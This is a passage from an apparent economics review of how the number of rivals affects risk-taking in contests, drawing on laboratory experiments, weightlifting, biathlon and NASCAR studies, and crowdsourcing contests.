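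Letina's projects differ in cost but not in their chance of success, so his theorem is about the variety of projects, not their riskiness. Extra firms in his model fund more expensive projects, while extra firms in the race with three paths choose paths that are less likely to succeed. In both models, some projects go ahead only because there are enough firms.

Variety can still be too low. A firm deciding whether to be a project's only developer ignores both the benefit to customers and the profits its rivals would lose. Letina found that in a large class of markets for identical goods, firms always try too few approaches to cutting production costs. He therefore recommends that governments subsidise projects that are expensive to develop and have a high potential payoff.

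## Laboratory experiments that vary the number of contestants

Outside a laboratory, contests with many entrants usually differ from those with few in other ways too. They may offer bigger prizes or attract bolder people. An experimenter can randomly assign people to small or large groups, keep the rules the same and compare their choices. The experiments below that do this are small, and none has groups of more than eight people.

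### Opening boxes in groups of two and eight

In *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, Spadoni and Potters (2018) had 178 subjects play 20 rounds in groups of two or eight. Each round, subjects chose how many of 100 boxes to open. Ninety-nine boxes held a green chip, and one held a red chip that destroyed all the subject's green chips and deducted 50 points. Someone who opened 30 boxes had a 70 percent chance of 30 green chips and a 30 percent chance of none. Green chips were useful only for helping a subject win the group's prize of 1,000 points.

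Opening b boxes yields b(100 − b)/100 green chips on average, which is highest when b is 50. A contestant may want to open fewer or more than 50, depending on the rivals and on how chips turn into a prize.

Under one rule, the subject with the most chips always won. In a pair, a small pile wins whenever the other person hits the red chip, which happens 45 percent of the time if both follow the predicted strategy. In a group of eight, all seven rivals hit it only 3 percent of the time, so a small pile is nearly worthless. Under the other rule, each chip worked like a raffle ticket, so a subject with 51 chips against a rival's 50 had a 50.5 percent chance of winning instead of a certain win.

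| Rule | Group size | Boxes predicted | Boxes opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most chips win | 2 | 45 | 37.7 |
| Most chips win | 8 | 61 | 51.0 |
| Raffle | 2 | 25 | 36.3 |
| Raffle | 8 | 38 | 34.8 |

When the prize went to the subject with the most chips, subjects in groups of eight opened about 13 more boxes than those in pairs (p = 0.006). When a raffle decided the prize, group size had no detectable effect on the number opened (p = 0.96). The number of rivals therefore mattered when a small difference in performance decided who got the prize.

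The theory doesn't fully explain that contrast, because it predicts a rise of 13 boxes under the raffle as well. The raffle showed no such rise partly because pairs opened 11 more boxes than predicted, which left less room for an increase. When the contestant with the most chips won, groups of both sizes opened fewer boxes than predicted. Spadoni and Potters note that risk aversion would have this effect, since it gives the penalty for a red chip more weight relative to the prize.

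The gap widened with experience, as subjects in the other three conditions opened about 0.3 fewer boxes with each round, while those in groups of eight where the subject with the most chips won opened slightly more. Subjects opened about two more boxes in the round after they hit a red chip.

The evidence for large groups is thin. Spadoni and Potters had to discard four groups of eight because of a programming error, which left six under each rule. Groups also stayed together for all 20 rounds, so members could have learned to cooperate by taking less risk and avoiding the penalties, which is probably easier for two people than for eight. Under the rule that the most chips win, subjects took more risk in the last three rounds, possibly because cooperation was breaking down. If pairs cooperated and larger groups didn't, some of the 13 boxes reflect that cooperation rather than the effect of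 having more rivals to beat.

### Betting when the best bet is nothing

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, designed a contest in which nobody should gamble, whether there are two contestants or four. In each of 15 rounds, each of 192 Norwegian students started with 100 points and could bet any number of them in a lottery. A bet had an 80% chance of being lost and a 20% chance of paying back four times its size. Whoever then had the most points in the group won a cash prize, with ties broken at random.

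A subject who bets less than everyone else wins unless a rival's bet pays off. Against three rivals who all bet, this subject wins 0.8³, or about 51 percent, of the time, while the bettor with the most at stake wins only 20 percent of the time. If the three rivals bet nothing, a subject who also bets nothing has a 25 percent chance in the tie-break, compared with 20 percent from betting. With at most four contestants, betting nothing is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the rivals do.

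The experiment therefore tests for behaviour that equilibrium reasoning can't explain. A taste for risk can't justify betting, because a subject either wins the prize or doesn't, and betting makes winning less likely. Mistaken beliefs about rivals can't justify it either. If subjects in larger groups bet more, they must be reacting to something other than their chance of winning.

| Group | Bet nothing | Average bet | Average among bets above zero | Bet everything |
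|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 63% | 17.8 | about 48 | 6% |
| Four | 28% | 36.7 | about 51 | 12% |
| Four, told the winner's total | 20% | 50.5 | about 63 | 30% |
| Four, told the winner's total, lottery pays ten times the bet | 18% | 52.1 | about 64 | 25% |

Increasing the number of contestants from two to four doubled the average bet, almost entirely because more subjects bet. Those who bet staked about half their points in both cases. If group members had chosen independently, at least one of them would have bet in 60 percent of rounds in pairs and 99 percent of rounds in groups of four. The second figure would have been 84 percent even if subjects in groups of four had bet as seldom as those in pairs, because the groups were larger.

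In the first round, only 7 percent of subjects in one of the groups that learned the winner's total made the best choice. Among the groups that differed only in size, pairs bet 31 points on average in that round and fours bet 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap widened as pairs learned to stop betting, and by round 15, 75 percent of subjects in pairs bet nothing, compared with 28 percent in fours. A subject who plays safe against typical opponents wins about 61 percent of the time in a pair and 38 percent in a four, so pairs may have learned faster because they saw playing safe win more often.

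People might also make a mistake more often when it costs them less. If everyone else plays safe, a bet costs a subject about 5 kroner on average in a group of four and about 15 in a pair. But subjects did bet, and against opponents who bet as the average subject did, staking everything instead of nothing cost about 20 kroner in groups of either size. Lower costs can therefore explain the difference between group sizes only if subjects in groups of four wrongly expected their rivals to play safe.

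Eriksen and Kvaløy suggest that people follow a rule of thumb that winning requires taking risks, and that more competitive settings bring it to mind. They found some support for this in how subjects responded to the lottery's payoff. Subjects bet about the same when the lottery paid ten times the bet, which doubled the stake on average, as when it paid four times, which lost a fifth of it on average. So they were probably trying to win the contest rather than collect points, but using the wrong strategy.

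### More rivals or fewer winners

With one prize, increasing the group from two to four also cuts the share who win from a half to a quarter, and either change could have made subjects bet more. Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016) raised this problem in *Risk-taking in tournaments* and ran an experiment in which every group had four members and only the number of winners changed.

In each of 15 rounds, business students divided 1,000 lira, the experiment's currency, between a safe project and a risky one that did well one time in five. Putting everything in the safe project always gave the best chance of a prize. Over the 15 rounds, students put 4,678 lira (31 percent of their money) at risk when one of the four contestants won a prize, and 1,839 lira (12 percent) when three did. The share of winners can change risk-taking even when the number of rivals stays the same and nobody has a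 good reason to take risks.

Much of the difference here may arise because gambling is a worse mistake when three people win than when one does. If everyone else plays safe, a student who gambles cuts her chance of a prize from 25 to 20 percent with one winner, but from 75 to 20 percent with three. The gap between the winning and losing prizes was the same in both cases. The analysis leaves out 25 of the 124 students, who missed the time limit or didn't invest all their money in at least one round, but including them gives the same conclusions.

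Taking risks could be advantageous in the two experiments by Gaba and Kalra mentioned earlier. Subjects chose between groups of customers with the same average sales but different variance, and most followed the one-half rule. Of Gaba and Kalra's other three experiments, two varied sales quotas and one examined the reasoning of people who departed from the theory.

In all these experiments, the experimenter chose the prizes that subjects competed for. When Andersson and colleagues had subjects play under four prize schemes and then rank them, the winner-take-all contest was the least popular. Outside the laboratory, people who dislike such contests can stay away, so those who enter may be more willing to take risks than a random sample of students.

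### Choosing every outcome and its odds

Experiments with boxes or lotteries offer only a few gambles, but Fang and colleagues let 336 students at Wuhan University design their own. Each student placed 100 markers, each worth a 1 percent chance, on scores from 0 to 50, with an average of no more than 9. A student could put all 100 markers on 9 and score 9 for certain, or put 75 on 0 and 25 on 36. The computer then drew a score from each student's markers and ranked the group. Students played 20 rounds in the same group and saw the others' scores but not their markers.

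The students faced seven contests that separate the effect of more rivals from the effect of a smaller share of winners. The contests in the first three rows below differ in the number of contestants. The other contests each have four contestants and the same total prize money as the second row, but divide it more evenly. Spread is the standard deviation of the scores a student chose, averaged over students and rounds.

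| Contest | Spread predicted | Spread chosen | Skewness predicted | Skewness chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two contestants, one winner | 5.2 | 6.2 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Four contestants, one winner | 10.2 | 9.2 | +1.06 | +0.40 |
| Six contestants, three winners | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0 | −0.42 |
| Four: 270, 90, 30, 10 | 7.5 | 5.9 | +0.64 | −0.14 |
| Four: 190, 130, 70, 10 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Four: 150, 140, 100, 10 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
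| Four: 130, 130, 130, 10 | 3.4 | 3.8 | −1.06 | −0.97 |

Increasing the number of contestants from two to four without adding prizes raised the spread from 6.2 to 9.2 and changed the skewness from slightly negative to positive. Both changes were statistically significant and in the predicted direction. But the spread grew by about half, while theory predicted that it would nearly double. Students in pairs gambled somewhat more than predicted, and students in fours somewhat less.

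Scaling, which adds rivals and prizes in proportion, had no detectable effect on spread. In theory, going from two contestants with one winner to six contestants with three winners should raise the spread from 5.2 to 6.8. The observed spread went from 6.2 to 6.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The distribution of markers across scores fits the theory better than the totals do. The theory predicts that students in the larger contest will avoid scores near the average of 9. The share of markers on 8, 9 and 10 did fall, from 17.4 percent to 12.7 percent, and the share on zero rose a little. But students in pairs put 7 percent of their markers above 18, twice the share in groups of six. In theory nobody scores above 18 in either contest, because a higher score uses up budget without winning more often. These high scores widened the spread in pairs and may have hidden the effect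 of scaling.

As predicted, the spread of scores was widest when one winner took nearly everything and narrowest when only the last contestant lost out. Students came close to the predicted spread when prizes were fairly equal but fell short when they were steep. Fewer students than expected chose the best gamble for a steep contest, which produces many scores near zero and a few very high ones. Even with prizes of 270, 90, 30 and 10, which should have led to lottery-like gambles, skewness was slightly negative.

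Fang and colleagues' comparison of two contestants with four rests on few people. They had 12 groups in each contest, so only 24 students, in a single session, competed in pairs. All three experiments, including those of Spadoni and Potters and of Eriksen and Kvaløy, started from pairs. With one prize, the one-half rule predicts that the change comes with the third contestant. None of the experiments compares, say, four contestants with eight, so they provide much more evidence on going from two contestants to a few than on adding one more to a larger field.

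### Watching rivals take risks

Extra rivals may also change behaviour by giving contestants more people to watch. Eriksen and Kvaløy found that contestants in groups of four who learned the winner's total bet about 14 points more than those who didn't. They also bet more after a round in which the winner had a high total. When the total was exactly 100, which meant that the winner had bet nothing, the others were more likely to bet nothing in the next round.

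The winner's total gives contestants a misleading picture of gambling, because it shows a bet that paid off but not the ones that failed. If everyone bets, at least one person wins the lottery in 36 percent of rounds in groups of two, 59 percent in groups of four and 89 percent in groups of ten. Members of larger groups would therefore see a successful gamble more often, even if each bet were just as unwise. Eriksen and Kvaløy didn't test this, because their pairs never learned the winner's total.

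Competition can make people more careful when they have no information about their rivals. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024), in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, asked subjects to predict whether most of 15 face-down cards were red or green. Subjects could turn over some cards before predicting, which made that forecast more accurate but left fewer resources for others. Without information about their peers, subjects who competed for rank checked more cards than subjects paid for their own results. Competitors checked fewer cards when they saw both the strategies and the scores of their peers, but seeing only one of the two had little effect. The experiment did not vary group size, but it suggests that the results of experiments that do could depend on what contestants learn about each other.

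People in pairs also respond to what a rival does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* paired 338 participants for a race in which an unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one, but raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, and neither did participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task. Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show whether more rivals would strengthen this response or weaken it because participants stopped keeping track of them.

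### Gambling without a contest

Some people may gamble in these experiments because they enjoy it. Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, tested this with two-player contests based on Seel and Strack's model. Each player watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by one every quarter of a second, with downward moves more likely. The player could stop it at any time and had to stop at zero. The higher final number won, and neither player saw the other's number.

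A contestant can benefit from waiting for a likely small gain, even when each move is more likely to be downward and waiting loses points on average. As in Nutz and Zhang's contest, the theory predicts the largest losses when the odds are moderately unfavourable. The subjects behaved this way, and the differences were at least as large as predicted.

But the same subjects also faced the moving number without an opponent, under payoffs that made stopping at once the best choice according to standard expected-utility theory. They kept gambling, and the pattern across weak, moderate and strong downward tendencies was similar to that in the contest. Embrey and colleagues conclude that the contest was not the only cause of the subjects' behaviour, and that a taste for risk probably contributed.

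Competition didn't always increase risk-taking. When the downward tendency was strong, subjects were more likely to stop at once against an opponent than alone, as if competing made them take the decision more seriously. When it was moderate, which is when the contest gives the strongest reason to wait, they showed signs of waiting for strategic reasons.

People can care about their rank even when there is no prize for it. Brookins and colleagues describe an experiment by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler in which subjects chose investments and learned where they stood relative to others. Those who were behind preferred assets with a small chance of a large gain, and those ahead preferred the reverse, whether or not their pay depended on rank.

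A fixed taste for gambling can't by itself explain why groups of different sizes behave differently, since it would raise risk-taking in all of them. It does make the level of risk in any one group a poor test of the theory. Pairs opened 37.7 boxes and bet 17.8 points, but they would probably have taken some risk even without a rival, so the effect of competition has to be measured by comparing groups. If people enjoy gambling more in a crowd, the difference between groups would reflect both enjoyment and strategy. Separating them would take an experiment that changes the number of people in the room while keeping each person's pay independent of the others.

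## Evidence from weightlifting, biathlon and motor racing

Professional sport has larger fields and bigger rewards than laboratory experiments, and the athletes have spent years learning which risks are worth taking. But nobody randomly assigns athletes to large and small fields, and most studies of risk-taking in sport measure the effect of something other than the number of rivals.

Suppose a skier is eighth in a race of 30, with three rivals less than five seconds away. Her rank is eight, the crowding around her is three, and the field size is 30. Each of these can change while the other two stay the same. Her rank changes if she overtakes one of the three rivals, the crowding falls if the group spreads out in the same order, and the field grows if 30 slower skiers join at the back.

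Most of the models above are about the number of competitors, and they assume that every competitor has a real chance of winning. Adding thirty slow skiers to a biathlon would hardly change what a strong skier has to do to win. Crowding, meaning the number of rivals close to an athlete, may therefore be a better guide to how many serious rivals she has, although it depends on how the race unfolds as well as on how many people entered. The studies below measure how much risk individual athletes take, but none estimates the chance that at least one athlete takes an extreme risk.

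### A sport in which athletes announce their risks

Most contest records show only results, so researchers can't tell a cautious plan that went well from a risky one that partly worked. Weightlifters, however, announce the weight they will attempt before each lift. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses these announcements to separate the risk athletes chose from how well they then performed. Its data cover 41,550 attempts by 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006.

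In weightlifting, each athlete has three attempts at the snatch, in which she lifts the bar overhead in one movement, and three at the clean and jerk, in which she lifts it to her shoulders first. Her score is the sum of her best successful lift of each kind. After a success she must add at least 1 kg, and after a failure she can repeat the weight or try a heavier one. Athletes choose weights they may well fail to lift. In the clean and jerk, 81 percent of first attempts succeed, compared with 32 percent of third attempts.

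Genakos and Pagliero treat a heavier announced weight as a riskier choice, because each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points on average but makes a success count for more. A heavier announcement isn't a mean-preserving spread, though, because it also changes the lifter's expected result. For example, a lifter with a 56 percent chance of lifting 150 kg would have about a 53.6 percent chance of lifting 152 kg. Choosing 152 kg cuts her average result from 84 kg to about 81.5 kg if she has no successful lift yet, but raises her average gain from 1.1 kg to 2.1 kg if she has already lifted 148 kg.

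An athlete's best and worst ranks during a competition differ by 6.4 places on average, so Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same athlete at different ranks within the same competition. Announced weights were lowest in first place, rose until about sixth place and then fell. An athlete in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than she would have in first, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Between 11th and 15th place the difference from first disappeared. A simpler method that adjusts less for the effect of earlier lifts on both rank and the next announcement gives the same pattern, but with a peak of only 0.9 kg.

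The biggest increases came between the ranks where the prizes differ most. In the simpler estimates, moving from first to second place added 0.40 kg and moving from third to fourth added 0.24 kg, more than any other step between neighbouring ranks. Medals go to the top three, and medallists get most of the sponsorship and, in some countries, money or a civil service job. An athlete in fourth place therefore has less to lose from a failed lift than one in third, who can lose a medal.

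In most of the two-firm races above, the trailing firm gambles no matter how far behind it is. Lifters well down the ranking behave more like Liu's follower, who gives up. A lifter in 15th place will not win a medal by lifting a few more kilograms.

### Leaders who miss

Genakos and Pagliero also found that, at the same announced weight, athletes were at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed when they were sixth than when they were first. The leader's lighter bar doesn't make up for this, because 1.8 kg less weight raises the chance of success by only about 2 points.

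This result appears only when each athlete is compared with herself. Across athletes, rank and success show no clear relation, because better lifters tend to rank higher and also lift more reliably.

Genakos and Pagliero think pressure is the most likely cause. Athletes' success rate was about 13 percentage points lower at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships, and about 9 points lower among those who entered both kinds of competition in the same year. Tiredness explained little of the difference between ranks. Genakos and Pagliero also report similar results for competitive diving, which rewards agility more than strength.

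The evidence so far is about rank, not the number of competitors. A lifter in sixth place has five people ahead of her whether ten people entered or 40. The older studies that Genakos and Pagliero cite are also about rank. For example, Grund and Gürtler found that losing soccer teams were more likely to make a risky substitution, but a soccer match always has two teams.

### More lifters and closer lifters

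Genakos and Pagliero included the number of competitors as a control in some of their estimates. Having ten more competitors was associated with announced weights that were 0.08 kg heavier, about a fifth of the effect of moving from first to second place. For a given weight, it was also associated with a success rate 4 to 7 percentage points lower.

These figures are a weak test of the theory. Genakos and Pagliero were not studying field size, and competitions that attract more lifters may differ in other ways, such as prestige. The extra lifters may also have had no hope of a medal, in which case the top athletes would have had no reason to respond to them.

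The distance to the nearest rivals had a much larger effect. Compared with when the athletes ranked just above and just below were both close, lifters announced 1.2 kg more when only the one above was close, and 1.2 kg less when only the one below was close. Lifters seem to weigh the rank they could gain against the rank they could lose. Announcements when both rivals were far away were no different from those when both were close, though only 1 percent of observations fell into that group.

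Athletes also took more risk when more of their rivals had similar scores. Genakos and Pagliero called competition intense when more than half the field had scores within 10 kg of an athlete's own. Usually about a quarter did. In intense competition, athletes announced heavier weights, and their success rate at any given weight was about 14 percentage points lower. Because the measure is a share, ten close rivals count as intense competition in a field of 15 but not in a field of 30, so it can't show what happens when a field grows.

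### Chasing the rival above

In a bench press competition, each lifter has three attempts to lift the heaviest weight they can. Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, analysed about 246,500 performances from an open archive of these competitions. They are amateur events without prize money, so any response to rivals comes from wanting to rank higher.

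Lifters attempting lighter weights go first, and each has about a minute after an attempt to declare her next weight. By then, a lifter usually knows what the rival ranked just below her has done and declared, but not what the rival ranked just above her will try next. Nishihata and Otani therefore estimated the weight that a lifter would expect the higher rival to attempt. They considered only these two rivals because about 70 percent of lifters keep the same rank from one attempt to the next, and most of the others move by one place.

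Lifters responded most to the rival above them. For every extra kilogram between their result so far and the weight they could expect that rival to attempt, they added about 0.45 kg on their second attempt and 0.41 kg on their third. The figures for the rival below were 0.11 kg and 0.06 kg. Men responded more strongly than women, but both responded more to the rival above.

This measure of pressure increases as the rival above pulls away, whereas crowding increases as rivals get closer. It also includes only two rivals, however many people entered. It shows which rivals lifters watch when they choose how much risk to take, so it is relevant to field size only if extra entrants change who those two rivals are or what they attempt.

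On the third attempt, lifters were about 4 percentage points less likely to succeed when success would have taken them past the rival above, and about 3 points more likely when failure would have let the rival below overtake them. When Nishihata and Otani simulated competitions in which lifters could not react to their rivals, most lifters chose lighter weights and achieved less on average. Much of the extra risk therefore appears to have been worth taking.

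### Skiing faster and missing more

Biathlon combines cross-country skiing with rifle shooting. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) studies races in which athletes ski five laps and stop after each of the first four to shoot at five targets. They must ski a 150-metre penalty loop for each miss. Skiers who race to the shooting range save time on the lap but arrive out of breath, and may lose more time by missing than they saved.

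The model treats this choice as a contest for a single prize. A contestant's result is her starting position plus her speed, minus a random loss from mistakes. Working faster raises her best possible result and her average loss by the same amount, so it produces a negatively skewed, mean-preserving spread of her results. Every contestant also has a preferred speed and dislikes departing from it.

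Suppose that every skier loses an average of 10 seconds to mistakes. One of them speeds up, which saves her 10 seconds of skiing time but doubles her average loss from mistakes to 20 seconds. The table shows how her chance of winning changes if the others don't speed up. The last column uses the model's formula for equal contestants, in which the reward for a little more speed is proportional to ((n − 1)/n)², where n is the number of contestants.

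| Contestants | Chance if she keeps the old speed | Chance if she speeds up | Reward for a little more speed, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 51% | 44% |
| 5 | 20% | 46% | 64% |
| 10 | 10% | 43% | 81% |
| 30 | 3% | 40% | 93% |
| 60 | 2% | 40% | 97% |

A contestant who speeds up gains even against one rival, because on most days she makes no large mistake and the extra speed is enough to win. She would not gain against one rival from a symmetric gamble. With more rivals she gains more, and everyone speeds up until the reward matches the disadvantage of leaving their preferred speed. Most of the change comes with the first few rivals. Going from two contestants to five multiplies the reward for speed by more than two and a half, while going from 30 to 60 raises it by less than 4 percent.

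Gürtler and colleagues also allow some contestants to start ahead of others. Those behind always work faster than they would like to. Those in front might work faster or slower, since they may win just by avoiding mistakes. When the gap between the two groups is small, an extra rival in either group makes everyone work faster.

A larger gap can reverse that. Suppose a laggard is 10 seconds behind one leader, a mistake loses 10 seconds on average, and everyone moves at about the same speed. By the model's formula, adding a second leader cuts the laggard's reward for extra speed by about a third, because both leaders now have to make mistakes. So in this model, as in those where gambling costs money, extra rivals can discourage risk.

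### The last stretch before the final shooting

Gürtler and colleagues tested the model on 130 biathlon World Cup races from the seasons 2016/17 to 2021/22. Fifty were mass starts, in which 30 athletes set off together. The other 80 were pursuits, in which 60 athletes set off at intervals set by the results of an earlier race. In both formats, the first to cross the line wins, so athletes can see their position during the race. The researchers measured risk by the time each athlete took over the last part of the fourth lap, just before the final shooting.

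The first step in the biathlon analysis was to check that skiing faster before shooting reduces accuracy. An athlete who skied the stretch before the shooting one standard deviation faster missed about 6 percent more targets. In the men's mass start at the 2017 World Championships, one standard deviation was 2.9 seconds on a stretch that took 101 seconds, and the average athlete missed 0.63 targets in the final shooting. Skiing that much faster would raise the average to 0.67.

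Each miss in that race was associated with roughly 29 seconds of penalty time, so the extra misses would add about one second on average, while the faster skiing saves 2.9 seconds. These figures imply that skiing faster improves the average result, whereas the model assumes that it leaves the average unchanged. The figures may leave out time that tired skiers lose on the last lap. Or athletes may ski faster on days when they feel strong and also shoot well. In either case, speed at this point in the race reflects more than a willingness to take risks.

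The main estimates relate an athlete's speed to the number of rivals within five seconds of her at the start of the stretch. They control for her current rank, her skiing and shooting earlier in the race, and her usual performance that season.

| Rivals within five seconds | Extra speed if they are ahead (standard deviations) | Extra speed if they are behind (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
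| 2 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

The data clearly show that athletes ski faster with rivals ahead and, as in the model, each additional rival adds less speed than the one before. Rivals behind matter far less, perhaps because a skier can't see them. In the 2017 race, one rival just ahead would have made an athlete about 0.6 seconds faster over the stretch. At the estimated rate, that produces only one extra miss in about 130 final shootings.

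Biathletes skied 0.018 standard deviations faster when the nearest rival ahead was one second closer, and this effect faded for rivals several ranks away. They also skied about 0.08 standard deviations faster if overtaking everyone within five seconds ahead would have brought an extra 1,000 euros. The money they could lose to those behind had no clear effect.

Gürtler and colleagues also surveyed 111 biathletes about their attitudes to risk. Those who called themselves willing to take risks skied the stretch faster, which supports using speed as a measure of risk-taking. But they responded to nearby rivals in the same way as the more cautious athletes, so differences in attitudes to risk don't explain the result.

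### Thirty starters or sixty

The table shows the number of nearby rivals, not the number of entrants. The 130 races have two field sizes, but the estimates can't be used to compare them. Gürtler and colleagues measure each athlete's time relative to the others in her race and remove anything that all of them share, including the number of starters. A skier with two rivals close ahead is treated the same in a field of 30 as in a field of 60.

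Biathlon mass starts and pursuits have paid the same prize money since 2016/17, and only the top 20 athletes receive any. Comparing them would therefore come close to testing the effect of adding competitors without adding prizes. It wouldn't be a clean test, because some athletes start a pursuit already far behind. The model also predicts almost no difference between 30 and 60 equal contestants.

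The 20 prizes rise steeply toward first place, but a skier in 12th place still gains by passing the one in 11th. If only the winner received a prize, that move would gain her nothing unless she went on to win, so the response to nearby rivals might be weaker or limited to athletes near the front.

Gürtler and colleagues draw advice for managers from their results. A manager who wants employees to take risks should run a competition among many people of similar ability and hide the interim standings, so that everyone thinks the race is close. In jobs where one mistake can be a disaster, managers should avoid ranking employees. The races support the advice about similar ability better than the advice about having many competitors, because they show what athletes do when rivals are close.

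### Slipstream or strategy

A skier just behind another gets some shelter from the wind and has someone to set the pace, so she might ski faster near rivals without meaning to take a risk. Gürtler and colleagues checked for this in two ways.

One check used sprint races, in which athletes start 30 seconds apart and are ranked by total time, so athletes near one another on the course may be far apart in the standings. If shelter or company alone made people faster, it should do so here too. Athletes with somebody within five seconds ahead were only 0.02 standard deviations faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence against a large slipstream effect, but the comparison is imperfect. When two athletes meet in a sprint, one has often just caught the other, and a slower skier gives less help than a rival of the same speed.

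The other check compared the third and fourth laps. Slipstream should help equally in both, but the final shooting makes strategy more important in the fourth. In the simplest version, each extra rival ahead was associated with about 0.09 standard deviations more speed in the third lap and 0.11 in the fourth. Roughly four-fifths of the fourth-lap association was therefore already present in the third. That part could reflect slipstream, pacing or early strategy, and the comparison can't separate them.

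Rivals behind a skier provide a cleaner test, since they don't shelter her from the wind. Each additional rival behind was associated with a speed about 0.01 standard deviations higher in the third lap and 0.05 higher in the fourth. This pattern looks like strategy, but the effect is small.

### Crashes in stock-car racing

In motor racing, a driver who tries to pass through a narrow gap may gain a place or wreck the car. Several researchers have therefore used crashes in NASCAR, the main American stock-car organisation, to measure risk-taking. In *Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) found that drivers crashed more often when rivals just below them in the championship standings were close enough to threaten their rank. In biathlon the rivals ahead mattered more, but that study looked at places within a race, which a skier can win back in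 minutes, rather than standings built up over a season.

Crowding in the standings, crowding on the track and the number of cars in the race are three different things. A driver can have many close rivals for fifth place in the championship while the starting grid stays the same size.

Crashes are also a rougher measure of risk-taking than announced weights, because one driver's reckless move can add several careful drivers to the accident count. NBC Sports (2023) cautions that a driver involved in an accident did not necessarily cause it. When its figures were published, Kyle Larson had been in 14 accidents that brought out a caution in the 2023 season, more than any other driver, but the count doesn't show how many he caused.

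*Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style* (Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski, 2012) examined the Chase for the Cup, a season-ending playoff in which the top drivers compete for the title while lower-ranked drivers race alongside them. The playoff races had more accidents, although a simple count of contenders would predict less risk-taking because fewer drivers could still win the championship. But each playoff race also matters more to the remaining contenders, and the study's comparison does not separate this effect from that of having fewer contenders. Before the playoff, a driver's rank predicted accidents better than the points gap to the leader, so drivers may have cared more about their position than about how far behind they were.

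*Heterogeneous Ability and Risk Taking in a Rank-Order Tournament* (Yaskewich, 2017) comes closer to studying a change in the number of rivals. Many drivers from NASCAR's top series also used to race regularly in the Nationwide Series, a lower division for less experienced drivers. Since 2011, each driver has had to choose one national series in which to compete for the championship, so those who chose the top series could no longer win the Nationwide title. Yaskewich tested whether the remaining contenders then drove less aggressively and found only weak evidence that they had fewer accidents.

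The direction of the result agrees with the theory, but the rule removed the strongest contenders from the title race rather than a random few. Weaker contestants have more reason to gamble against stronger ones, as the model of unequal contests showed, so the regulars might have taken fewer risks even if an equal number of ordinary drivers had replaced the stars.

Athletes bear much of the harm from their own failures, which also limits how far these results apply to other contests. A lifter who overreaches loses an attempt, and a biathlete who arrives at the range out of breath and misses has to ski a penalty loop. A racing driver can harm others, but she also risks her own car and body. This gives athletes a reason for caution that is weaker for a fund manager investing other people's money. If nearby rivals lead even these athletes to take somewhat more risk, people who can pass their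 losses on to others might respond more strongly, but studies of these sports cannot measure by how much.

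## Software and design contests with more entrants

Companies that want a new logo or a faster algorithm sometimes open the job to anyone and pay only for the entry they like best. These contests suit research on the number of competitors better than sport does, because the organiser records every entry, including the losing ones, and researchers can compare contests with similar tasks and the same rules but different numbers of entrants.

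### Why a sponsor may welcome failures

Sponsors of the logo contests described below offered a prize of about $250 and received 96 designs on average, or about $2.60 per design. The designers were not paid for rejected entries. Moreau (2025) notes in *The Power of Losing Ideas in Crowdsourcing Contests* that the snack company Lay's received 2.8 million submissions for one contest and awarded a single prize of $1 million. Such a sponsor loses little more than the time it takes to look at a bad entry, but can gain a great deal from an exceptional one. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich argue in *The Best Idea*, a draft of an article published in 2010, that most organisations seeking an innovation would rather have 20 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 21 that are merely good.

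Suppose a safe entry is worth 100 to the sponsor, while a gamble is worth 300 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth only 30 on average, so a sponsor with one entrant would want the safe entry. If four entrants gamble independently, at least one succeeds 34 percent of the time, and the best entry is worth 103 on average. With 20 entrants gambling, that average rises to 264.

A sponsor who uses every entry has the opposite interest. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) give the example of sales managers who run contests to maximise total sales. Twenty gamblers would bring in 600 altogether, compared with 2,000 from 20 people who played safe.

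A sponsor can also encourage risk-taking through its choice of fees and prizes. In the model of *Submission Fees in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021), contestants take more risk when they must pay to submit a result, so these fees can benefit a sponsor who wants more experimentation. In *The Creativity Contest*, an experiment on employee creativity, splitting the same prize money among more winners led participants to submit more ideas on average, but the ideas were less novel.

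### More draws and bolder draws

Extra entrants can improve the best entry in two ways, as in the contests where contestants choose their own odds. They add more attempts, which makes a very good one more likely even if nobody changes their approach, and they may lead each entrant to try something riskier.

If entries' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of five entries averages 61.6, the best of 20 averages 68.7 and the best of 100 averages 75.1, only because there are more entries. If the 20 entrants switched to bolder ideas with the same average but a standard deviation of 15, their best entry would average 78. Matching that with ordinary ideas would take more than 200 entrants.

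The winning entries alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but the losing entries can help. If more entrants only means more attempts, a typical entry is much the same in a large contest as in a small one. If having more rivals makes people take bigger risks, the losing entries also become more varied as contests grow.

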